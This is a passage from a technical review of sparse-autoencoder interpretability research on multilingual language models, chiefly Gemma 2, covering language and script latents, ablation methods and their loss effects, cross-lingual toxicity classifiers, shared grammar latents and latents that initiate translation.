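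The similarity between scripts also varies between models. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study with 30 Serbian sentences, found a similarity of 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model (270M parameters) and 0.65 in the 27B. The larger study found 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of dictionaries. We would therefore need to measure Gemma 2 directly, and its 2B model may well share less between scripts than the 27B model in the table.

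### Separating script from context

The code-switching and romanisation results conflict less than they seem to. Script can't explain why a Spanish prefix makes the French latent less active on a French noun, because both languages use Latin letters. The Korean latent also becomes less active on a Korean noun after a Spanish prefix, even though the noun is still in Hangul, so it must depend partly on context. But its activation falls less than the French latent's, which may be because the Hangul letters help keep it active.

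The findings still conflict. Romanising a whole Hindi text leaves the language of the context unchanged, so a latent that followed only that language should behave the same in both scripts, but most of the latents that Verma and colleagues selected did not. I suspect that many language latents combine several clues from the nearby text, and that an unusual script is a very strong clue. The difference between residual stream and MLP dictionaries may also explain some of the conflict.

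A direct test would put the same token, such as the digit 7, after four versions of a sentence and measure the Hindi latent's activation on that token. Marathi is useful here because it is a different language written in the same script as Hindi, Devanagari.

| Text before the digit | If the latent follows the current token | If it follows the script of the context | If it follows the language of the context |
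| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi in Devanagari | same in all four | high | high |
| Hindi in Latin letters | same in all four | low | high |
| Marathi in Devanagari | same in all four | high | low |
| English | same in all four | low | low |

A latent that combines clues would give intermediate values in the second and third rows. The test needs a few hundred sentences, romanised the way people write Hindi online, and should exclude any that the model can't translate. Running it with the dictionaries for both the residual stream and the MLP outputs would show whether the choice of dictionary explains the disagreement.

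The answer may also depend on the layer. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studied Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts and in Latin letters, using Llama models and Cohere's Aya models. A simple classifier could distinguish the two scripts almost perfectly in late layers but did little better than chance in early ones, which is surprising because the two versions share few tokens. The paper also found a single direction at each layer for switching scripts. Adding these directions throughout the model changed the script of the output while largely preserving its meaning. If Gemma 2 has a similar direction, comparing it with the decoder direction of a supposed Hindi latent would be a quick way to see how much of that latent is about script.

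### Whether a written label holds in other languages

Many researchers don't run tests like these and rely on a latent's label instead. Public directories such as Neuronpedia provide these labels, which are short descriptions that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the latent most. A label can contradict the ranking that selected the latent. Andrylie and colleagues generated descriptions for their language-specific latents, and one that their method assigned to English turned out to respond mainly to commas and spaces in several languages.

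Karne tested whether labels about content, such as "musical instruments" or "political leaders", hold when the language or script changes. The test used latents whose labels described a topic or meaning and that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the latent is inactive.

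| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases. They also missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, even though the words were identical. Karne suggests that the latents are least reliable on the forms that are rarest in training data, which would fit the order of the columns. The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat inflated, because Karne chose latents that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. This doesn't affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts, since Karne used neither Serbian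 version to choose the latents.

A miss can result from an incomplete label or the test's design, even when the latent detects its concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's top examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences at least partly contained the labelled concept. In the other cases, the latent had been active on English and Russian sentences that didn't contain the concept at all, so the label was incomplete even in those languages. The test also measures activity only at the last token. A latent for musical instruments might be active on the word for "violin" in the middle of a Serbian sentence but inactive by the full stop, which would count as a miss.

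These numbers don't carry over directly to Gemma 2, but there is little reason to expect its labels to be more reliable. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on mostly English text. In Gemma 3, Karne found a wider gap in the 1B, the smallest model tested for this. At the deepest layer tested, its latents missed 54% of Serbian versions, compared with 6% of English paraphrases. Until someone has measured a Gemma 2 latent at every token on translations of the same sentences, I would read a label such as "violent content" as a guess about the kind of text the label was written from, probably English.

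Karne excluded labels that name a language, such as "Korean text", so these need a separate check. Besides translations, the check for "Korean text" has to include Korean written in Latin letters and Korean words inside sentences in other languages.

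## Ablating language latents and measuring the loss in each language

A latent's activations can correlate closely with French text without affecting the model's output. To test whether the latent has an effect, researchers remove it while running the model on text in several languages, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises in each. A rise only on French text would suggest that the model uses the latent for French. The two common ways to remove a latent can give different results.

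### Two ways to remove a latent

Latent zeroing subtracts only what the latent contributes to the reconstruction:

x′ = x − f_s(x) d_s

Here f_s(x) is the activation of latent s and d_s is its decoder direction. An inactive latent contributes nothing, so zeroing it changes nothing.

Directional ablation ignores the activation and removes everything that lies along the latent's direction:

x′ = x − (d̂ · x) d̂

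Here d̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and the dot product d̂ · x measures how far x extends along it. Afterwards, x′ has no component in that direction.

The invented example from the introduction to sparse autoencoders shows how much these can differ. The activation was x = (3.4, 3.7, 2.0). Latent A, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), had an activation of 5.0, and we supposed that it follows French. Latent D, with direction (−1, 0, 0), was inactive because its value before the threshold was −3.4. Suppose that D follows Thai.

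| Operation | Resulting activation | Latent A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3.4, 3.7, 2.0) | 5.0 |
| Zero latent D | (3.4, 3.7, 2.0) | 5.0 |
| Ablate D's direction | (0, 3.7, 2.0) | 2.96 |

Directional ablation removed a "Thai" direction from a French token and cut the French latent's activation by two fifths. It removed 3.4 units, of which 3.0 came from latent A, whose direction overlaps with D's, and 0.4 came from the remainder, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An overlap this large would be unusual in a space with 2,304 dimensions, but smaller ones are common.

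Latent zeroing is limited because, as Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content*, no edit to the latents can change the remainder. In Gemma 3 4B, they found a signal for defaulting to English that behaved like a single direction in the residual stream, but no set of latents reproduced its effect. Directional ablation, by contrast, removes the part of the remainder that lies along the chosen direction.

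Zeroing can therefore understate how much a direction matters. It may also be too weak for some purposes. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting latents to zero was ineffective for removing knowledge from Gemma models and that negative values were necessary.

Directional ablation can overstate a latent's importance, because it also removes what other latents contribute along the same direction. Zero also may not be a neutral value for the component being removed. Suppose French text has a component of 50 along some direction, and text in every other language has 30. Ablation removes all 50 from French and 30 from the other languages, although only 20 is specific to French. Replacing the component with its average in the other languages would remove only those 20.

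Deng and colleagues used directional ablation, a method from earlier work on refusal and on whether models recognise the entities they are asked about. They describe it as a way to "zero out" a feature, but it differs from setting the latent's activation to zero. Andrylie and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed multiple of each latent's highest activation at every token, in several layers at once. Where a latent is inactive, this pushes the token's representation opposite to the latent's direction. Because the methods differ, the effect sizes in the two studies are not comparable.

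### How the loss changed in each language

For each language except English, Deng and colleagues took the two latents with the highest ν at a given layer and ablated both directions at that layer only. They then compared the change in loss on text in that language with the change on text in the others. They repeated this for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In all three models, the loss rose much more in the target language than in the others, and the size of the rise varied widely between layers. Deng and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the sizes can only be estimated. In their more detailed charts for three languages, the vertical axis ends at about 8 for French latents in the 2B model and 6 in the 9B, and at about 12 for Spanish and Thai latents in both. If the axes were scaled to fit the curves, the largest rises are close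 to these limits.

Such rises would be enormous. An increase of 6 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 400, and an increase of 12 divides it by about 160,000. A model that gave equal probability to each of its 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5. If Gemma 2's normal loss on Spanish text were 2, a rise of 12 would bring it to 14, which is worse than that. A loss that high would require the model to concentrate its probability on wrong tokens, not just lose its ability to predict Spanish. This could happen if it gave high probability to tokens from another language.

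The differences between layers are hard to interpret because the ablations remove different amounts. Judging by the scales of Deng and colleagues' charts, the highest ν in Gemma 2 2B is around 10 at layers 0 and 8, around 30 at layer 16, and several hundred at layer 25, the last layer. Loss could rise more at a late layer just because the ablation removed a longer vector. Dividing each rise by the ratio of the removed vector's length to the whole activation's length would make the layers easier to compare.

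Wong and colleagues did a fairly close replication on Llama 3.1 8B. They also ablated the top two latents per layer, but selected them by filtering with random tokens instead of by ν. They measured the loss on 100 sentences per language that they hadn't used to find the latents. Ablating Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese latents raised the loss substantially only in the matching language, and the effect was generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese. The result therefore doesn't depend on Deng and colleagues' ranking method, or on latents that happen to suit the sentences used to choose them. As in their ranking, though, Portuguese was the only Romance language, so the test would miss any effect on a close relative.

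English was the exception, with almost no change in loss at most layers. The top English latent was barely active even before ablation, so we can infer little from this result about how the model handles English.

Andrylie and colleagues report the same general pattern for MLP outputs in Llama 3.2 1B, where suppressing a language's latents hurt predictions mainly in that language. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it holds across different selection methods, interventions and places in the model.

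### Removing two French latents at once

Deng and colleagues looked at French in more detail. They ablated the first-ranked French latent, the second-ranked one, and then both, and measured the loss on French, Spanish and Japanese text.

| Text | Effect of ablating French latents in Gemma 2 2B | Both together, compared with the sum of the separate effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | Largest of the three | Greater in some layers |
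| Spanish | Large in some layers | About equal in all layers |
| Japanese | Nearly zero in all layers | About equal in all layers |

They call the French result synergistic and conclude that the latents of any target language have this relationship. Their additional charts for Spanish and Thai latents and for the other two models show similar patterns. But the claim about any language goes further than the evidence, which covers three languages and shows the effect only in some layers.

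Redundancy could explain this. If later layers can detect French from either latent, removing one does little harm and removing both does a lot. Andrylie and colleagues found that latents for the same language are often active on the same tokens, and some have moderately or highly correlated activations. This is consistent with redundancy, although latents that are active together can still have different functions.

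The shape of the loss function could also produce the effect without any redundancy. In an invented example, the model gives the correct French token a probability of 0.9, so the token's log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], are 2.2. Removing either latent lowers the log-odds by 2, and the latents act independently, so removing both lowers them by 4.

| Removed | Log-odds | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Rise in loss |
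| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Either latent | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Both latents | −1.8 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 1.85 |

The separate rises add up to 0.99, but the joint rise is 1.85, nearly twice as much. This happens because the loss barely changes while the model is fairly confident in the right token, then rises steeply. If each removal lowered the log-odds by only 0.1, the joint rise would be 5% more than the sum. So we should expect large disturbances to look synergistic and small ones to look additive, which is roughly the contrast between French and Japanese.

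The additive results for the other two languages are weak evidence. On Japanese text, the separate effects and the joint effect are all close to zero. On Spanish text, if the second French latent causes nearly all the damage, ablating the first as well makes little difference, and the joint effect will match the sum whether or not the latents interact. Better evidence of synergy would come from comparing the effects in log-odds, or from ablating pairs of unrelated latents whose separate effects on French are just as large.

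When two decoder directions aren't perpendicular, subtracting the projections one after the other, as Wong and colleagues do, doesn't fully remove both. For example, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), removing the first direction leaves (0, 1). Removing the second then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first. Removing the plane that the two directions span would avoid this and make the result independent of the order.

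### Where French and Spanish overlap

In nearly a quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers (7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15), the second-ranked French latent is also one of the top two for Spanish. Ablating the French latents in these layers therefore also removes one of the main Spanish latents, which explains why the ablation substantially increased the loss on Spanish text in some layers.

The ranking score makes overlaps like this likely, because a latent shared by two of ten languages has only a slightly lower ν. For these layers, the ablation shows that the pair of latents matters for French and perhaps for Romance languages more generally. Deng and colleagues' claim that ablation leaves other languages almost unaffected holds much better between French and Japanese than between French and Spanish.

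Averaging over the other languages can hide this. If an ablation raises the loss by 1.8 in Spanish and not at all in eight other languages, the average rise is only 0.2. Reporting the largest rise in any other language alongside the average is therefore safer.

Ablating a latent for one language could also affect unrelated languages. Latent 13788 at layer 10, which Deng and colleagues use as an example of a Chinese latent, has a mean activation of 16.5 on Chinese text. Its mean is zero on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but 4.7 on Japanese and 2.5 on Korean. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, but modern Korean text rarely uses them, so shared script can't easily explain the Korean activation. Measuring the loss on Japanese and Korean after ablating the latent would show whether these smaller activations matter.

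### Controls that are still missing

Deng and colleagues compared their top latents with a random one when ranking them, but they report no ablation of a random direction or of other directions equally active on French text. Measuring the loss in other languages controls for general damage to the model, but it doesn't show that the language latents are more important for French than anything else the model uses when reading French.

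Part of the specificity also follows from how the latents were selected. If a latent is inactive on Japanese text, zeroing it can't change the loss there. Any latent that is active only on French would pass this test, including one for a French style of quotation mark. Directional ablation can change the loss even where a latent is inactive, as latent D showed, so the nearly unchanged loss on Japanese is somewhat more informative than it would have been with zeroing.

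Ablating a random direction is an easy control to run, but it is too weak by itself. In a space with n dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√n of the vector's length. For Gemma 2 2B this is 1/48, so ablating it would probably have hardly any effect. The controls below are more demanding.

| Control ablation | What a similar rise in French loss would suggest |
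| --- | --- |
| Subtract a random vector as long as the one removed for French | The size of the change matters more than its direction |
| Ablate a latent that is equally active on French but shared across languages | The French latent is no more important for French than other active latents |
| Ablate a French-only latent for a narrow pattern, such as one verb ending | Being active only on French is enough to produce the result |

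Verma and colleagues did include random controls when they ablated neurons in Gemma 2 2B. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Ablating neurons selected on both normal and altered text raised perplexity far more than ablating random sets did in English, French and Chinese, and somewhat more in Hindi. But in several languages, ablating other sets of selected neurons raised perplexity less than ablating random sets did, or lowered it. Without the random sets, a small rise from these neurons could have been mistaken for evidence that they matter.

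The same caution applies to latents. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that translation latents in Gemma 2 and 3 still need a causal test even when they appear repeatedly. Ablating the language latents has large effects in the target language, so matched controls are unlikely to eliminate the finding, but they could considerably reduce the part of the effect that can be attributed to language.

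### Does a higher loss mean a lost ability?

Deng and colleagues conclude that ablation can cause a model to lose its abilities in one specific language. The loss alone can't establish this, because predicting the next word of a French text requires the model both to work out what should come next and to expect it in French. If each token belonged to a single language, we could separate the two:

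p(token) = p(French) × p(token given French)

loss = −ln p(French) − ln p(token given French)

Suppose that before ablation the model gives a probability of 0.99 to continuing in French and, within French, 0.14 to the correct token. Its loss is 0.01 + 1.97 = 1.98. If an ablation lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the loss rises to 6.91 + 1.97 = 8.88. The model still ranks French words as before, but now gives most of its probability to other languages. An ablation that damaged the model's ability to predict French words could produce the same loss by lowering the second probability instead.

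French shares many tokens with other languages, including digits, names and pieces of words, so the separation is only approximate. It would still be useful to measure how much probability the ablated model gives to tokens that are common in French, and how well it chooses among them. These measurements would also show whether the very large increases in loss in Deng and colleagues' charts come from the model switching to English.

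*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, tested production and comprehension separately. Suppressing a single French latent stopped the model from producing French but did not affect its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The study concludes that this kind of intervention changes what a model tends to write without removing what it knows. The comprehension result is more relevant here than the MMLU score, because the standard MMLU is in English and a model could do well on it without understanding French.

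This is a good reason to doubt that Gemma 2 loses its knowledge of French when its French latents are ablated. It doesn't contradict the measurements, because a model that could still comprehend French but assigned it a low probability would have a high loss on French text and a normal loss on Japanese, which is what Deng and colleagues found. It also doesn't settle what happens in Gemma 2, because the two experiments used different models and dictionaries, and Deng and colleagues removed two latents at a time at every depth. An ablation in an early layer comes before most of the model's processing of the sentence, so it might damage comprehension even if an ablation near the output doesn't.

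Qian and Scherrer provide separate evidence that Gemma 3 handles the choice of language and the content of a text somewhat independently. They took prompts that asked Gemma 3 4B to translate a passage into English and copied the residual stream vector at the last token into prompts asking for another language. At layer 16 of 34, this switched much of the output to English and raised its similarity to the correct English translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was the same whether the vector came from the same passage or a different one, so the vector carried an instruction-like signal for English but little usable information about the passage. Vectors from the same passage worked better only from layer 17 onward.

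Researchers could easily test comprehension in Gemma 2 by giving the model French passages with multiple-choice questions and ablating the French latents in one layer at a time. The model would answer with a single letter, which requires no French output, so a drop in accuracy would indicate damage to comprehension, provided that the same ablation didn't lower accuracy on English versions of the questions. Gemma 2 9B is the better candidate because the smaller model may already answer too many of the French questions wrong for a further drop to be visible.

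## Finding shared latents and testing whether they do the same work in each language

Some of Gemma 2's latents are active on text in many languages. Such a latent might represent a topic, a grammatical category or a task independently of the language, which could help explain how English training affects answers in Korean or Arabic. The same idea motivates comparisons of latents for harmful and safe answers across languages. But "shared" can refer to three findings that differ a lot in strength.

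| Standard | What researchers have to show | How a latent could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared activation | The latent is active on text in each language | It is inactive, or much weaker, in some of them |
| Shared prediction | Its activation is a sign of the same thing in each language | It marks insults in English but any informal text in Chinese |
| Shared effect | Changing it alters the output in the same way in each language | Zeroing it stops the model from translating English but not Chinese |

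A latent that passes one standard may fail the next. Shared effect doesn't require shared activation either, because adding a latent's decoder direction while the model processes Thai text might change the output even if the latent never activates on Thai on its own.

### Activation in ten languages

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared activations in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They put English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian in a high-resource group, meaning languages with plenty of text to train on. Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi made up a medium-to-low-resource group. For each layer they calculated

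gap = (mean activation in the high-resource group − mean in the other group) / mean in the high-resource group

The gap was 18.06% at layer 0, peaked at 26.27% at layer 6, and was 19.89% at layer 25, the last layer.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025) examined the same model in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and found that shared latents dominate the early layers, while the middle layers have both shared and language-specific ones. A latent can be active in every language and still be much weaker in some, so this finding is compatible with a gap that peaks at layer 6.

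Sin and colleagues' choice of phrases probably accounts for part of the gap. For each latent, they took the English phrases from the directory Neuronpedia on which it reached at least 80% of its highest activation. They cut each phrase to seven tokens, centered on the token where the latent was most active, and machine-translated it into the other nine languages. So only the English versions were selected for strongly activating the latent.

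Suppose a latent treats English and Hindi identically. In both languages, its activation on relevant phrases is 14 half the time and 6 the other half, depending on details of wording that are lost in translation. The 80% rule sets a cutoff of 11.2, so it keeps only the English phrases at 14. Their Hindi translations are still split evenly between 14 and 6, with a mean of 10. This selection alone makes the latent appear 29% weaker in Hindi.

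The published gap compares group averages, which dilutes English's advantage. If English averages 14 and the nine other languages all average 10, the high-resource group averages 10.8, and the gap is only 7%. But English could have a much larger effect. If activations were equal in the nine other languages and E times as high in English, the gap would be (E − 1)/(E + 4), which reaches 26% when E is about 2.8. That value is plausible, because Sin and colleagues report mean activation ratios to English of between 0.05 and 0.57 for the nine languages. This wide range suggests that the nine also differ among themselves, but we can't tell by how much from the gap between the groups. The gap would be much easier to interpret if the high-resource group excluded English.

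Translation could widen the differences among the nine. A window of seven tokens often starts and ends in the middle of a sentence, which makes it hard to translate well, and Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may be worse for lower-resource languages. Some latents also respond to a particular English word or spelling. These latents should be inactive on a Malayalam translation, so their inactivity is not a deficit in Malayalam.

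A simple check would be to reverse the procedure by choosing phrases that strongly activate each latent in Malayalam and translating them into English. If the selection of phrases causes most of the gap, activations should now be lower in English. If they are still lower in Malayalam, the difference must come from the model, the dictionary or the translations.

The model tends to be less accurate on three multiple-choice benchmarks in languages with a larger activation gap from English (correlations between −0.93 and −0.95). Sin and colleagues fine-tuned the model to bring activations in other languages closer to the English ones, which raised Malayalam activations at layer 20 by 87.69%. They describe the benchmark improvements as modest but consistent, though their Malayalam results don't support this.

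| Malayalam benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 26.34% | 27.77% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 29.05% | 25.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29.44% | 27.03% |

Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the model started barely above chance. Accuracy fell on two of the three tests even though activations rose sharply. Weak activations may well result from the model's poor Malayalam rather than cause it.

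### Toxicity classifiers trained on English

One way to test whether latents predict the same thing across languages is to train a classifier on them in one language and apply it in another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for toxic text in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, using layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens of a text and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1, or a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to classify texts as toxic or not.

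They trained one classifier on English and others on each test language. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. They also compared the 20 most important latents in the English classifier with the top 20 in each of the others. The last column gives the approximate number of shared latents, calculated from Jaccard similarities that range from 0.061 to 0.237.

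| Test language (base 9B model) | F1, trained on that language | F1, trained on English | Top-20 latents in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 2 |

The instruction-tuned model gave similar results, with scores up to 0.024 higher for the English-trained classifier. The classifier transfers well to Russian but hardly at all to Chinese, given that random guessing on balanced data would score about 0.5 if the F1 is averaged over the two classes, as elsewhere in the paper. The classifier works better on languages that share more top latents with English. This is consistent with shared latents being what makes the transfer possible, but four languages provide only weak evidence.

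Language may not be the main reason for the drop in scores. Gallifant and colleagues also translated the texts into English before classifying them, and no score changed by more than 0.003. If the English classifier failed on Chinese because the model represents Chinese insults with different latents, translation should have helped. The texts in different languages aren't translations of one another, so the Chinese set may contain different kinds of toxicity, or its annotators may have used a different standard for toxicity. Machine translation may also soften abuse, which would hide some of the benefit of translating. Applying the English classifier to human translations of the same toxic sentences would separate these explanations.

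The small overlap between the top 20s is also hard to interpret without a control. When several latents are often active on the same texts, a classifier can give weight to any of them, and a slightly different sample can change which ones rank highest. The overlap of 8 for Russian would be impressive if two classifiers trained on separate halves of the English data shared only 10 of their top 20, but not if they shared 19.

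The successes are also weak evidence about individual latents, because the classifier can use every latent in the dictionary. Some might indicate toxicity in English and something else in Russian without lowering the overall score much. In the paper's overall multilingual comparison, a classifier that used the residual stream directly did about as well as one that used latents (0.792 against 0.794 at layer 20 of the base model). So the model's activations contain information about toxicity that partly carries over between languages. To show that a particular latent has the same meaning in each language, researchers would have to choose its threshold on English text and report its precision and recall separately for every other language.

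### Shared grammar latents in Llama and Aya

Grammar suits this kind of test because linguists have already labelled it in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B. They trained their own autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer and used annotated sentences from 23 languages. For each grammatical category in each language, such as number in German, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from the model's activations.

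They then estimated how much each latent contributed to each probe's prediction and kept the top 32. For some categories, up to half of these latents were shared across languages. One latent in Llama was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have gender.

Ablating every latent that was in the top set for at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these reduced it to 64%, so a small number of latents accounted for most of the effect. Ablating the latents specific to one language reduced accuracy much less. That comparison may favour the shared latents, though, since a latent with a large effect is more likely to reach the top 32 in several languages. A fairer comparison would match the two groups by effect size in a single language.

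The model never uses the output of the probes that researchers add, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single latents during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They set one latent for tense, gender or number to a multiple of its highest observed activation and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one latent was often enough to produce the intended change, and other grammatical categories usually stayed the same. But some changes failed or produced nonsense, and some latents that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the model's translations.

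The right multiple also differed between languages and between categories. If a plural latent needs a larger multiple in German than in French, its effect is still loosely shared, but using one setting for every language could miss the effect in German or produce garbled French. The experiments are good evidence that some shared latents are causal in Llama and Aya. They don't show that Gemma 2 has equivalent grammar latents, although Gemma Scope's dictionaries would make it fairly easy to look for them.

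### Searching for latents that start a translation

For Gemma 2, the most direct tests of shared effect concern translation. When asked to translate, the instruction-tuned 2B model often fails to do so, and may instead describe the passage in English or reply to it as if it were a message. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched in three stages for what they call translation-initiation features, latents that make the model begin translating.

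The first stage used 98 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and kept each latent that was active in at least 60% of the prompts at one or more of three places: the end of the source text, the name of the target language, and the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates out of about 426,000 latents.

Next they looked for a consistent effect. They set a latent s to a fixed high value α and recorded how the autoencoder's reconstruction changed:

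v = reconstruction with s set to α − normal reconstruction

They scaled these vectors to length one and measured how much of their variation lay along a single direction, where 1 means that all the vectors pointed the same way. A cutoff of 0.95 left 45 candidates.

This is a weaker test than it sounds. The decoder is linear, so for any one latent the formula reduces to

v = (α − f_s(x)) d_s

As long as α is above the normal activation f_s(x), v points along the decoder direction d_s for every prompt, so every latent is perfectly consistent with itself. Wu and colleagues got lower scores because they pooled the vectors of all the candidates in a layer, so a latent scored well if its decoder direction was close to the main direction of that pool. Their scores describe the geometry of the dictionary and don't measure what the model does next.

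The last stage, intervention, does test behaviour, by multiplying a latent's activation by 0 or 2 at every step while the model writes its answer. COMET, a neural network that measures translation quality, scored each output against the source text and a human reference. Its scores are given here on a scale of about 0 to 100. A language model also judged whether each output was unfaithful to the source, counting replies in the wrong language and refusals to translate as unfaithful.

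Latents with high consistency scores had much larger effects than the rest. Doubling latent 2291 in layer 12 raised COMET by 4.4 points for English to Chinese and cut unfaithful outputs from 19.15% to 10.42%. It also raised COMET by 1.2 to 2.8 points for Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the search had used only Chinese. Latent 3517 in layer 13 gave similar results. But every test involved translating from English with an English instruction, so the latents could still depend on English.

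### One latent out of 22

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* tested this in the same instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. It ran the search separately in four settings, each with less English than the one before, and then looked for latents that appeared in all four.

| Translation | Language of the instruction | Latents found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Chinese | English | 42 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 |
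| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 |

The four lists shared 22 latents. This is a strong result when judged by shared activation, because all 22 were frequently active whichever language the source, translation or instruction was in.

The study then zeroed and doubled each of the 22 latents on 862 sentences not used in the search. It changed them only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. A latent that starts translation should raise COMET when doubled and lower it when zeroed. Only latent 5717 in layer 10 clearly did this in all four settings. The table shows the change in COMET for this latent and for two that didn't.

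| Translation (instruction) | 5717, layer 10: doubled / zeroed | 8119, layer 24: doubled / zeroed | 348, layer 25: doubled / zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Chinese (English) | +4.61 / −5.85 | +1.80 / −3.07 | −1.96 / −8.82 |
| Chinese to English (Chinese) | +2.33 / −0.49 | −1.13 / +0.84 | −19.72 / +2.96 |
| Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | +5.22 / −3.96 | +1.01 / −1.89 | −4.52 / −8.74 |
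| Chinese to Japanese (English) | +3.66 / −4.79 | +0.91 / −1.44 | −8.70 / −12.07 |

Latent 8119 is the more instructive failure. It behaves like a translation latent from English to Chinese and from Chinese to Japanese, and its effects reverse only when the model translates into English. Testing it only on English to Chinese would have missed this. One possible explanation is that it pushes the output away from English, which would help when the model is about to reply in English by mistake and hurt when English is the right answer. Translating from Japanese or Russian into English would be a quick way to test this explanation.

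Zeroing a latent isn't enough to establish what it does, as latent 348 shows. Zeroing it lowers COMET by more than 8 points in three settings, more than zeroing latent 5717 does, and by that test alone it would look like the most important of the three latents. Doubling it also makes translation worse in every setting. The model seems to work best with this latent near its usual value, at least when translating into Chinese or Japanese, which isn't how a latent that starts translation should behave.

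Most of the others had effects of less than a point, with signs that varied between settings. One exception was latent 3151 in layer 11. Doubling it lowered COMET and zeroing it raised COMET in all four settings, by up to 2 points, so it does have a shared effect, though not the one the search was meant to find.

So many latents may have failed partly because the consistency filter was weak. To apply it, the researchers zeroed a latent and recorded the change in the model's activation at the last token. If they recorded the change at the same layer and token where they zeroed the latent, it is always −f_s(x) d_s, and any latent active there would pass. The 22 latents would then be little more than those that are often active on translation prompts.

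### How far latent 5717 carries over

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* then tested latent 5717 in 23 settings, including the original four, with combinations of English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In every setting, doubling it raised COMET, by between 1.00 and 7.46 points, and zeroing it lowered COMET, by between 0.49 and 8.93 points. All these changes were statistically significant. On a simpler measure based on matching characters and words, zeroing lowered the score in all 23 settings, and doubling raised it in all but one, Japanese to Chinese with a Japanese instruction.

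The direction of the effect is therefore very consistent, but its size varies. Five of the settings involve translation from English into Chinese and differ only in the language of the instruction.

| Language of the instruction | Normal COMET | Change when doubled | Change when zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 63.33 | +4.61 | −5.85 |
| Chinese | 68.61 | +3.70 | −5.09 |
| Vietnamese | 65.00 | +3.61 | −4.66 |
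| Russian | 68.60 | +1.67 | −2.78 |
| Japanese | 57.67 | +1.57 | −2.60 |

Both changes are less than half as large with a Japanese instruction as with an English one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the latent does less for the model in Japanese. Multiplying an activation by α changes the residual stream by

x′ − x = (α − 1) f_s(x) d_s

so the push is proportional to how active the latent already was. If latent 5717 is half as active after a Japanese instruction, doubling it gives half the push. Adding the same fixed amount of d_s in every setting would separate the two explanations. If the effects then became equal, the latent would have the same role in each language but be harder to activate in some of them.

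The effects also depend on the target language, and are smaller for English. Averaged over the four settings that translate into English, doubling the latent adds 1.6 points and zeroing it removes 1.1. Over the other 19 settings, doubling adds 3.2 points on average and zeroing removes 4.3. Gemma 2's instruction tuning was in English, so the model probably replies in English by default, and the latent may have less to correct when English is the target.

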